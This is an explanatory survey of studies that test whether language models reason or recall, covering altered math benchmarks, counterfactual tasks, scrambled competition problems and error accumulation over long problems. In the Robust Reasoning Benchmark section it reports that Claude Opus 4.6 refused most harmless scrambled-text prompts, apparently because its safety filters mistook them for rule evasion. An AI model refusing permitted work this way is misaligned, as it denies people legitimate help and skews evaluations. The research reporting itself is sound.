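The change in a model's average score doesn't show how many individual results changed. Suppose a perturbation makes one model fail 113 problems it had solved and solve 100 it had failed, while another model loses 18 and gains 5. Both have a net loss of 13 problems, but the second is much more consistent. To tell them apart, researchers need to record whether each model solved each original problem and its perturbed version.

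*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on 1,000 pairs of problems from GSM-Symbolic, each made up of an original and a new version. Prompted with worked examples that showed the steps, the model got 97.9% of the originals right and 96.6% of the new versions.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 961 | 18 |
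| Original wrong | 5 | 16 |

The 1.3-point drop comes entirely from the 23 pairs where the result changed. If new names and numbers made no difference on average, each of these pairs would be equally likely to change in either direction. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 5 would then occur only about 1% of the time, which suggests that the drop is real.

That calculation treats the 1,000 pairs as independent, but they come from 100 templates, so each original problem appears about ten times with different variants. One template that the model handles badly could account for several of the 18 failures. The 1% therefore overstates the evidence for a drop, and the drop is small in any case.

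Kutakh also tried program-aided prompting, in which the model wrote Python either all at once or step by step. This should have removed most arithmetic mistakes, but it didn't make the model more robust. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points with a single program and 1.4 points with step-by-step programs, and the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. So most of the remaining errors were probably not arithmetic.

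Some of these failures may have come from misreading the problem, and the problem's wording was sometimes at fault. In one problem, Allan has 40 cannolis and twice as much corn. He buys 60 more cannolis and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". If this means 40 fewer than the 60 he bought, he ends up with 200 items. If it means 40 fewer than the 100 he now has, the total is 240. On modified versions of this problem, both ways of using Python failed on 9 out of 11 attempts, and written reasoning failed on 2.

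### When "$5" becomes "5 dollars"

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) reported much larger effects from even smaller changes in *Fragile Reasoning*. They rewrote 677 GSM8K problems by either replacing the characters' names or changing the format of the numbers, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". The table shows how often three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters solved the original but failed the rewritten version.

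| Model | New names | New number format |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% |

Han and colleagues call these changes flips, and they count only those from a right answer to a wrong one. If a model went from right to wrong on 20% of problems and from wrong to right on 18%, its flip rate would be 20%, but its accuracy would fall by only 2 points. The flip rates are therefore compatible with the small effect of changing names in GSM-Symbolic.

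The rates for number formats are harder to believe. The percentages are shares of all the problems, so Mistral must have solved at least 63.1% of the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues measured accuracies of 40% and 56% on GSM8K for the versions released before and after the one Han and colleagues used. If its accuracy was near those figures, writing "5 dollars" made it fail nearly every problem it could otherwise solve. A marking error could produce the same pattern, since a program that expects "18" may reject "18 dollars". A mismatch of this kind badly distorted one of Pushkin and colleagues' scores for Qwen.

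Han and colleagues also looked for the source of the flips inside the networks. Like Brauer and colleagues, they checked which tokens each layer favored. They recorded the first layer where the top token differed between the original and rewritten problems. In Mistral, this was layer 9.1 on average for pairs whose answers flipped and 11.6 for pairs whose answers didn't. The other two models also diverged about two layers earlier when the answer flipped.

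Next, they tried to repair 60 of each model's failures by copying part of the network's internal state from its run on the original problem into its run on the rewritten one, one layer at a time. Copying at least one of the layers restored the right answer for 43 of Llama's failures, 3 of Mistral's and none of Qwen's. The researchers concluded that the error passes through a few identifiable places in Llama and is spread widely through the other two models. The best method for correcting the errors permanently fixed only 12% of Llama's, 7% of Qwen's and 5% of Mistral's, even though Llama's should be easier to correct if they are concentrated this way.

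Switching off a single component somewhere in the network corrected about half of Qwen's failures, which doesn't fit this account well. It is odd that this worked so often when copying in the state from a successful run never did. Perhaps the model was nearly undecided in many of these cases, so almost any disturbance could change its answer. The analysis also focused on the point where the model gives its answer, so it may have missed mistakes in earlier steps. It supports the claim that similar models can fail in different ways better than it explains why they fail.

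### Writing new problems

A template changes the details of a problem but keeps its structure. Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI instead had people write a whole new test in the style of GSM8K. The result was GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems, which they describe in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). In one, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to make $24, so what price should he sell at? (He needs $264 in total, or $44 a share.)

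A new test is useful for this purpose only if it is as hard as the old one, so the researchers matched GSM1k to GSM8K. They asked writers for problems with a set number of steps, had other people solve them independently, and discarded problems until the sizes of the answers roughly matched. People offered a reward for picking out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The new problems were also no harder for people, who solved an average of 4.4 of them in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 from GSM8K.

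Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at nearly every size, which suggests that their GSM8K scores were inflated. But the strongest models of the time, including the best versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop.

Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for the strongest models' good results. Either these models reasoned well enough to solve new problems whatever they had seen in training, or their developers had kept test problems out of the training data more carefully. Zhang's team favored the first explanation because the largest Mistral model was the only one in its family without a gap, and Mistral seems unlikely to have taken special care with just that model.

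Even the models with inflated scores could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k, whose problems can't have been in its training data. This is evidence that such models do more than recall answers. But the problems are of a very familiar type, so solving them is weaker evidence that the models can solve unfamiliar types.

### Five small kiwis

Irrelevant information caused much larger drops in accuracy than new names and numbers did. Mirzadeh and colleagues made a version of their test, called GSM-NoOp, by adding remarks that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. ("No-op" is a programming term for an instruction that does nothing.) In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B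 subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

The remark lowered o1-preview's score from 92.7% on the ordinary new versions to 77.4%, GPT-4o's from 94.9% to 63.1%, and Phi-3-mini's from 80.7% to 18.0%. Solved examples often didn't help. Before the altered problem, the researchers showed models eight solved versions of the same problem without the remark, so the models only had to repeat the method with new numbers. Llama3-8B did no better, although some weaker models improved a lot. The researchers concluded that models turn statements into operations without understanding them, for example by often multiplying when a problem mentions a discount.

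A different explanation is that the models treated the remark as relevant because people don't usually mention details that don't matter. A test-taker told that five kiwis are small might guess that those five don't count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, tested this idea with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released its NoOp problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. GPT-5.5 then classified each remark as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant.

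On the full set, scores dropped about as much as in 2024. But GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the remarks as truly irrelevant, and on those problems the models' scores fell by 0 to 2 points, which is too little to distinguish from zero. The 117 include a remark that some of the boys in a problem are siblings of some of the girls. They exclude a remark that certain bags used to hold 8 kilograms each, which might leave a reader unsure which weight to use.

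This is good evidence that ambiguity causes much of the NoOp effect, at least for these three models. However, a language model decided which remarks to keep, and it may have rejected the ones that language models handle badly. Claude Opus kept 36% of the same remarks, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. That partly addresses the concern, but a panel of people would be a better check. The test also had only 117 problems, so it could miss a real loss of a few points, though not one of 30.

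Ambiguity doesn't excuse every mistake either. The kiwi problem asks how many kiwis Oliver has, so the five small ones count. A model that subtracts them misreads the question, although its arithmetic is correct and its steps are sensible under that reading. A model that makes such mistakes would be unreliable with real documents, which are full of irrelevant details.

### Scrambled competition problems

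Grade-school problems are now too easy to reveal much about the strongest models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) alters the text of problems from the AIME mathematics competition in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. A program can reverse every change exactly.

Three of the changes affect individual words, for instance by putting "not not" before numbers and adjectives, or swapping words for their opposites and supplying a glossary. Three mix the problem with another one, line by line, word by word or letter by letter. Three reverse the order of the sentences, the words, or the letters within each word. The other four lay the text out on a grid. In the "horizontal snake", alternate lines run backward, so "How many apples" might become "How many" on one line and "selppa" on the next. For every change except the double negatives, the prompt includes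 a description of the change and an instruction to undo it before solving the problem.

GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% across the 13 changes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Open models did much worse. Qwen3-30B lost 47%, and the smaller Nemotron-7B lost 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but for a different reason. Golikov and colleagues found that it had refused most of the prompts that rearranged individual characters. They suspect that its safety filters flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well Claude would have reasoned about those prompts.

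All the models handled changes to individual words fairly well, but the open models did badly when letters were out of order or spread over a grid. Qwen3-30B scored zero on some of these tasks. One likely reason is that models process tokens rather than letters. A common word such as "apples" may be a single token, while "selppa" breaks into several unfamiliar pieces, and the model has to work out which letters they contain.

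Scores also depended on the direction of the text. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth across the grid and 65% when it ran up and down. Qwen3-30B scored 16% and about 1%, respectively. Letters that follow each other down a column are far apart in the sequence of tokens the model receives.

The same models can solve these problems in their normal form, so these look like failures of reading. They may also be failures of reasoning, because the prompt gave the models a simple procedure, and following it correctly takes careful, step-by-step thinking in a novel situation. A person could do it slowly with pen and paper. On the task that wraps the text around a rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens and never got a right answer. Each response had a limit of about 32,000 tokens, so many of its attempts may have run out of room. A score on the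 combined task can't show whether a model failed at the unscrambling, failed at the mathematics afterward, or ran out of tokens. Asking models only to unscramble the text would have helped to separate these.

### Several problems in one prompt

In their second experiment, Golikov and colleagues changed what came before a problem but kept its text the same. They gave models several unrelated AIME problems in one prompt, all in their normal form, asked for a solution to each, and graded only the last. A model that could ignore the earlier problems should have done as well on the last one as when it saw that problem alone.

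All five open models became less accurate on the last problem, regardless of size (7 billion to 120 billion parameters). The commercial models lost less accuracy, but the researchers tested them only with one problem and with four, because of the cost.

The researchers attribute the decline to models attending to earlier problems while working on the last one. In the open models they examined, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and later layers went to those earlier problems and their solutions. They call this "intra-query attention dilution" and argue that a model's finished work interferes with its next task.

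The accuracy results are good evidence that earlier work can interfere with later problems. The attention figures show that the models drew on irrelevant text, but not that this caused the mistakes. Comparing attention in correct and incorrect solutions would be more informative. The mistakes might also have arisen because the models had learned to handle one problem at a time, or because they reasoned less about the later ones.

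Golikov and colleagues suggest that future models should be able to summarize their progress and clear away finished work partway through a chain of thought. For unrelated problems, users can already get much the same benefit by starting a new conversation for each one. Clearing away work is harder within a single long problem, because later steps depend on some of the earlier work and the model has to decide what to keep.

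## Do models reason or recall when a familiar problem is given a new answer?

When a small change to a familiar problem makes the old answer or method wrong, language models sometimes use it anyway. OpenAI's first reasoning models did this less than earlier models, but still did it. Such changes reveal more than the new names and numbers in GSM-Symbolic, which leave the method intact, because recall and reasoning now lead to different answers. But a model may also answer wrongly because the altered problem is harder, or because it took the change for a mistake by the person asking.

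### Monty Hall with transparent doors

In the Monty Hall problem, there is a car behind one of three closed doors and a goat behind each of the others. You pick door 1. The host, who knows where the car is and always reveals a goat, opens door 3 and offers to let you switch to door 2. You should accept. If the car is behind door 1, the host could have opened either of the other doors, so he opens door 3 half the time. If it is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. Each door starts with a 1/3 chance of hiding the car, so:

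P(car behind 2, given that he opens 3) = (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 2/3

Now suppose that the doors are transparent, and that you picked door 1 because you can see the car behind it. The starting probabilities are 1 for door 1 and 0 for the others:

P(car behind 2, given that he opens 3) = (0 × 1) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1) = 0

Switching is now certain to lose, and the host's choice of door tells you nothing.

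In a less obvious change, the doors still start closed, but the host chooses between doors 2 and 3 at random, opens door 3 and happens to reveal a goat. He was equally likely to open door 3 whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2, so the chance that it is behind door 2 is 1/2, and switching makes no difference.

A model that reproduces the well-known solution will recommend switching in all three cases. The transparent version is the easiest for anyone who notices the change, so difficulty doesn't explain a wrong answer well. Misunderstanding is more plausible, since a reader might assume that nobody would seriously ask such a pointless question. Asking the model whether the contestant can see the car can help check this. If it says yes but still recommends switching, it has registered the change and failed to use it.

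### Adding in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) included checks of this kind in a set of 11 "counterfactual" tasks. They took tasks that models did well and changed a rule that people normally take for granted, so that the general procedure stayed the same but the usual answers were wrong.

One task was adding two-digit numbers in unusual bases. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so the number after 8 is written 10. In 35 + 48, the last digits add up to thirteen, which is one nine and four ones, so the sum ends in 4 and the 1 is carried. Then 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 84, whereas in base 10 it would be 83. To check that a model understood the base, Wu and colleagues asked it which number came after a given one. These are GPT-4's results when the prompt asked it to think step by step.

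| Base | Next number | Addition, no examples | Addition, 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91.0% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 usually understood what base 9 was but got most of the sums wrong. An early version of Claude did far worse, with under 1% correct, but it also failed more than half of the next-number questions, so it may not have understood the task.

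The comparison between bases is the best evidence that familiarity matters. All four models that Wu and colleagues tested did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Adding in base 9 is hardly any harder than in base 8, and base 9 is closer to base 10, but bases 8 and 16 are much more common in text because programmers often use them.

The last column supports a more favorable view of GPT-4. Sixteen examples can't teach a system to add from scratch, so GPT-4 must have had most of the skill already, and the plain instruction didn't bring it out. Wu and colleagues emphasize that a gap remained even with the examples. GPT-4 seems to have had the skill, but it was less reliable than in base 10.

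Other tasks had similar results. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of short Python programs, but only 24.8% when told to number the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. When it had to give the coordinates of objects from compass directions, its score fell from 98% to 71% if north and south were swapped, and to 23% if east and west were. Wu and colleagues suggest that the first swap was easier because some plotting software draws its vertical axis upside down.

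Most scores under the changed rules were still better than chance, and models that did well under the usual rules tended to do well under the changed ones. Wu and colleagues therefore treat reasoning and reciting as the ends of a continuum. They also concede that some of the changed tasks may be harder. For example, a musician asked for the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key may recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it.

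### Competition problems that need a new method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each problem, one that the original method could still solve and one that looked almost the same as the original but needed a different method.

In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups of three and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the altered version, the three present in a particular order, and the task is to find the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. All three must still sit together, but the second presenter must also be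 in the middle, which happens in a third of those cases, so the answer is 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that all three must sit together, but then ignored the order and answered 1/12. It was right in half of its 20 attempts, and about three of its ten failures were of this type.

| Model | Original | Same method works | New method needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
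| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

All 18 models did worse on the problems that needed a new method. But the annotators deliberately made these problems mathematically harder, so the drop alone doesn't show that the models were relying on memory.

Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed 40% of them to memorization, meaning that the model kept an assumption or technique from the original problem. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figure was 25%. Since o1-mini got 21.5% of the harder problems wrong, a 40% share would mean that memorization lowered its score by 8 or 9 percentage points. But with only 20 errors, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 64%.

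Some errors also have more than one possible explanation. One altered problem asks for the smallest whole number that satisfies an equation, where the original asked for all of them. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini listed both 10 and 13 instead of just 10. The original question wasn't in the prompt, so the model may have recalled it and answered that version, or it may just tend to list every solution.

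Models rarely gave the original problem's answer. For 15 of the 18 models, that answer accounted for less than 10% of the errors on the harder versions. The models seem to have mostly carried over the original method instead.

Wholesale memorization produces a different pattern, seen in an older model, MetaMath-13B. It solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's public training set but only 5% of those from the test set. When the details were changed but the same method still worked, it scored 7% and 8%, so its advantage on the training problems disappeared. The model o1-mini scored above 93% in all four cases.

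In another experiment, Huang and colleagues put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. If models apply familiar methods without checking that they fit, this example should sometimes cause errors, and it did. For the large commercial models, it fixed between 24% and 40% of the earlier errors on the harder versions, but the new errors it caused canceled out most of the gain.

Extra difficulty is a less likely explanation when the problems are easy. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) cites a benchmark of simple text and image problems. The benchmark's creators changed key conditions in the problems and concluded that models were reciting solutions.

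### Why likely answers come more easily

The simplest explanation for these results is that models match patterns in their training data. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) turned this explanation into testable predictions. ("Autoregression" here means predicting the next word from the words before it.) They argued that models trained on internet text should do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. This should hold even when a task has a single correct answer that doesn't depend on how likely the text is.

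"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks, including shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common online as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13. When the shift was 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent but has little to do with the message.

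GPT-4 was also more accurate when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were likely sentences and 13% when they were unlikely strings of words. When reversing a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't. In one example, it counted 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 when there were 29. The number 29 appears much less often in text than 30.

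Bayes' rule shows how this could happen:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

Suppose a model's processing of the letters favors 29 over 30 by three to one, but 30 is ten times as common in its training data. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of ten to three in favor of 30, the wrong answer. If the processing favored 29 by a thousand to one, the model would nearly always answer 29. On this account, a model that works more carefully should be less affected by how common an answer is, though still somewhat affected.

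The results for o1 fit this only in part. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of o1 some of the same tests. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely, a gap at least as wide as GPT-4's. But it did much better than earlier models on rare versions of common tasks. For instance, it correctly formed acronyms from the second letter of each word 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters.

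Scores so close to 100% could hide a remaining difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting it alphabetically than in reverse. It was also better with the common cipher than with the rare one, except when the message was a very likely sentence.

A model can be biased toward likely text without remembering an answer. GPT-4 had presumably never seen that cipher message decoded as a sentence about the apocalypse. The bias can be useful, as when a person reading a smudged letter fills in the words that make sense. It causes errors when the right answer is improbable, and altered puzzles are designed to have improbable answers.

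### Chain of thought outside the training data

Because outsiders can't check what commercial models saw in training, the experiments in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* used small models trained from scratch on strings of letters. The models learned two operations. One, the shift cipher, moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so LAMP becomes YNZC. The other moves the first letter to the end, so LAMP becomes AMPL. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate result before its answer.

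The models trained on three of the four combinations of the two operations and were 100% accurate on those three. On the fourth, moving the first letter twice (LAMP, AMPL, MPLA), they wrote the correct intermediate steps every time but gave the correct answer only 0.01% of the time.

Models also reached right answers through wrong steps. Some had been trained only to apply the cipher and then move a letter. When they had to do the two in reverse order, they always gave the right answer, but never with the right steps. Both orders turn LAMP into NZCY, so a model could reach the right answer by following the order it had learned. The researchers conclude that chain of thought reproduces patterns from the training data and becomes a "brittle mirage" beyond them.

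The models quickly overcame this failure after further training in which the new combination made up only about 0.015% of the data. They may have needed very little beyond what they had already learned.

The paper also contains a theorem about how much worse a model can do on unfamiliar data. In simplified form:

test error ≤ training error + 2*B* × Δ + a term that shrinks with more data

Here *B* is the largest possible error, and Δ runs from 0, when the training and test data have the same distribution, to 1, when they have nothing in common. The bound guarantees good performance when Δ is small, but it doesn't predict bad performance when Δ is large. Once Δ reaches 1/2, the right-hand side is at least *B*, which no model's error can exceed. The evidence that chain of thought fails on new combinations therefore comes entirely from the experiments.

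It is harder to say whether this result carries over to large models. The researchers trained two of them, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same kind of letter problems and saw similar declines outside that training. This shows that narrow training produces narrow skills in larger models too. But large models are ordinarily trained on a huge variety of tasks, many of which combine familiar operations in new ways, so they have much more opportunity to learn that operations can be combined freely. The researchers acknowledge that their artificial setting may not capture the richness of natural language, and that they couldn't measure how far test questions were from the training data of commercial models.

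A fairer test of a large model would explain both operations in the prompt and ask for an unusual combination, with no extra training. The scrambled competition problems that Golikov and colleagues used come close to this. GPT-5.4 did nearly as well on them as on the normal versions, but several smaller open models did much worse.

### Tracing answers back to documents

If models only retrieved solutions, the documents that most influenced a correct answer should contain that answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for such documents in a sample of 5 million training documents, using two models from the company Cohere with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

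The most direct way to measure a document's influence would be to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. Ruis and colleagues instead estimated how the model's response would change if one document had counted slightly more in training:

influence = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*

The last term, ∇*L*, describes how the document pushes the model's parameters. The matrix *H* describes how the training loss curves around the trained parameters, and it converts that push into an estimated change in the parameters. The first term, ∇*f*, describes how much such a change would affect the response.

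They compared 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, with 40 simple mathematical ones. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions and 7% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Answers to some of the mathematical steps appeared elsewhere in the sample but had little influence.

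The influential documents for mathematical questions often showed how to solve the same type of problem. Some questions asked for the slope of a line through two points, which is the change in height divided by the horizontal distance. Between (1, 2) and (4, 11), the slope is 9/3 = 3. Formulas or code for calculating a slope appeared among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that was influential for one slope question also tended to be influential for others with different numbers.

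The sample was a small part of the training data, so it may have missed rare documents that contained the answers and mattered more. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the documents they found were so relevant and partly because models would hardly need rare documents for such simple arithmetic. They also say that their results neither rule out retrieval in other cases nor show that models reason robustly.

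These findings can be reconciled with the failures on altered problems. A model that has learned a procedure from many documents can apply it to numbers it has never seen, which is more than reciting answers. It will still go wrong if it applies the procedure where it doesn't fit, as Claude did on the round-table problem, or if it has rarely seen the procedure it needs, as with addition in base 9. Ruis and colleagues chose only types of problem that the models solved at least 80% of the time, so they mostly studied procedures that the models had learned well.

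Ruis and colleagues' evidence for general reasoning is also limited because documents that influenced one type of mathematical problem mostly didn't have a similar influence on other types, so the procedures seem fairly specific. Computer code was influential for all of them, however, and the researchers ask whether some kinds of data teach several skills at once. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) offers some support for this idea, since training models on abstract procedural data before the usual training improved what they later learned from language, code and mathematics.

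### People make similar mistakes

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, even though they know the ark was Noah's. We don't take this mistake as evidence that they can't reason.

People also find the same logic much easier in a familiar setting. In one version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards, each with a number on one side and a letter on the other, show 7, E, 4 and G. Which cards do you have to turn over to check that every card with an odd number has a vowel on its other side? The answer is 7 and G. A consonant behind the 7 would break the rule, as would an odd number behind the G. The E and the 4 can't break it, whatever is on the back. Typically, only about one person in ten gets this kind of puzzle right.

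Now suppose the cards describe four people in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. They show beer, cola, 25 and 16, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be at least 18. In this familiar situation, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, even though the logic hasn't changed.

Beliefs can also interfere with logical reasoning. Many people accept the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, since dogs also need water and aren't flowers. Wu and colleagues found a comparable effect in GPT-4, which judged 98.8% of logical arguments correctly when most of the premises agreed with common sense, and 82.7% after the researchers rewrote the premises to contradict common sense.

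So a wrong answer to an altered problem suggests that a person or model reasons unreliably when a familiar answer is available, but it is weak evidence that they can't reason. People and models may still differ in an important way in how well they recover. Wu and colleagues suspect that people could adapt to most of the changed rules if they had enough time, but they didn't test any people. GPT-4 got most of the base-9 sums wrong even when it could write out its steps.

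### What a catalog of failures can prove

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, argues that failures of reasoning are a reason to look for alternatives to language models. His main evidence is a review of such failures by researchers at Caltech and Stanford. (He discloses that one of them, Noah Goodman, worked with him at his first startup.)

The review classifies failures by whether the reasoning involved is embodied (about acting in the physical world), informal (based on intuition) or formal (based on logic). It also classifies them by how they arise. Fundamental failures come from the way language models are built and affect many tasks. Application-specific failures are confined to particular fields. Robustness failures occur when a minor variation in a problem changes the result.

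Only the fundamental failures would give much support to Marcus's conclusion, since developers might be able to fix the others without abandoning language models. It isn't always obvious which failures are fundamental. The preference for likely answers seems a good candidate, because it follows from how models are trained and was still strong in o1. But the weakness on rare versions of common tasks, which McCoy and colleagues trace to the same training, was much smaller in o1 than in earlier models.

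The review of published research is weak support for Marcus's claim that the latest systems still have major problems with reasoning, because it mostly describes older models and lists failures without showing how often they occur. The models that failed on altered problems in the studies by Wu, McCoy, Huang and their colleagues all came out between 2023 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. But this doesn't show that the newer models have overcome these weaknesses. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the tests, preferably with newly altered problems, because the published ones may now be in the training data.

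### How to separate recall from reasoning

Comparing a famous puzzle with an altered version isn't enough to show that a model is recalling the famous answer, because the altered version may be harder. A better experiment would add a third puzzle that has the same solution as the altered one but doesn't resemble anything famous. For the transparent doors, the third puzzle might be: "You are holding a red box and can see a ring inside it. Someone opens an empty blue box, then offers you a green box in exchange for yours. You want the ring. Should you trade?"

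Suppose that researchers wrote 100 such sets of three puzzles. These are some of the scores a model might get.

| Famous puzzle | Altered version | Unfamiliar puzzle, same solution | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 90% | The model reasons well, and recall rarely interferes |
| 95% | 60% | 90% | The model can solve the problem, but recall often interferes |
| 95% | 60% | 60% | The model often can't solve the problem in either form |

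In the second case, most of the errors should also repeat the famous answer or method. If the errors were scattered, something else about the altered puzzles, such as confusing wording, probably caused them. Huang and colleagues had no unfamiliar puzzles for comparison, so they had to read individual errors to judge how much recall contributed. The comparison between bases 8 and 9 comes closer to this design, because the two are about equally hard but one is much more common.

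A test that separates reasoning from recall would need new altered puzzles each time. People have discussed Monty Hall with transparent doors online for years, so a model's correct answer, that the contestant should stay, may also be recalled.

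## Does reasoning break down as problems need more steps?

Language models get less reliable as problems get longer, partly because a small chance of error at each step becomes a large chance over hundreds of steps. Reasoning models can follow a known procedure for much longer than earlier models could, reaching more than 2,000 steps in one 2025 test. But reasoning models of the same period failed puzzles that take only 11 moves, which the buildup of small errors can't explain.

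### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the answer. Its chance of getting *n* steps right is *p*^*n*. With 95% accuracy per step, it solves a 15-step problem 0.95^15, or about 46%, of the time. Its success rate falls to half at this length:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at which success falls to half |
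|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 95% | 14 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely change its score on one-step problems, but it would let the model solve problems about ten times as long with the same reliability.

The formula assumes that the chance of error is the same at every step, whatever happened earlier, and that the model never repairs a mistake. The second assumption fails if the model checks its work. Suppose it gets 1% of steps wrong, but checks each step, catches nine errors in ten, and redoes those steps correctly. Only about 0.1% of its steps then stay wrong, and the number of steps at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 to nearly 700. The first assumption fails if one mistake makes the next more likely, in which case success falls faster than the formula predicts.

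### Long multiplication in 2023

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued that transformers might be inherently limited on problems with many steps that depend on earlier ones. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and finding the largest sum from a list of numbers without using two neighbors. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right, and accuracy fell to nearly zero as the problems grew.

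After training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 was almost perfect on the sizes it had practiced but still failed on larger ones. The same happened when the training examples included the intermediate steps.

Dziri and colleagues then checked each line of the models' working. A line can be wrong because the model miscalculated, or because it calculated correctly from an earlier wrong result. Errors carried over from earlier lines were usually more common than new miscalculations, as one would expect if mistakes accumulate. When the trained GPT-3 multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size it hadn't practiced, 82% of its correct final answers had at least one error in the working. They took this as a sign of memorization.

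They also proved that success must decay with length under certain conditions. Let ε be the chance that a correct calculation goes wrong at the next step, and let *c* be the chance that a wrong one gets back on track. If both stay constant, then after many steps the share of correct calculations settles at:

c / (c + ε)

Dziri and colleagues assume that *c* is much smaller than ε, because a wrong number rarely leads back to the right one by luck. The share is then close to zero. This assumption is reasonable for a model that never rechecks its work. But if ε is 1% and a model that does recheck has a 9% chance per step of finding and fixing an existing error, the share settles at 90%. The proof therefore has little bearing on models that correct themselves, as reasoning models often do.

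Newer models still lose accuracy on long versions of the neighbors problem. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) repeated the test with detailed solution instructions in the prompt, to rule out that models didn't know the method. Accuracy fell as the problems got longer, following the curve predicted by the paper's error model, in which small errors accumulate.

### Following someone else's plan

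A model can fail a long problem because it doesn't know what to do next or because it makes a mistake while carrying out a step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls the first a failure of planning and the second a failure of execution, and introduces a task that needs only execution. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. The model then receives one word at a time, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "table" is 14 and "green" is −6, the totals are 14 and then 8.

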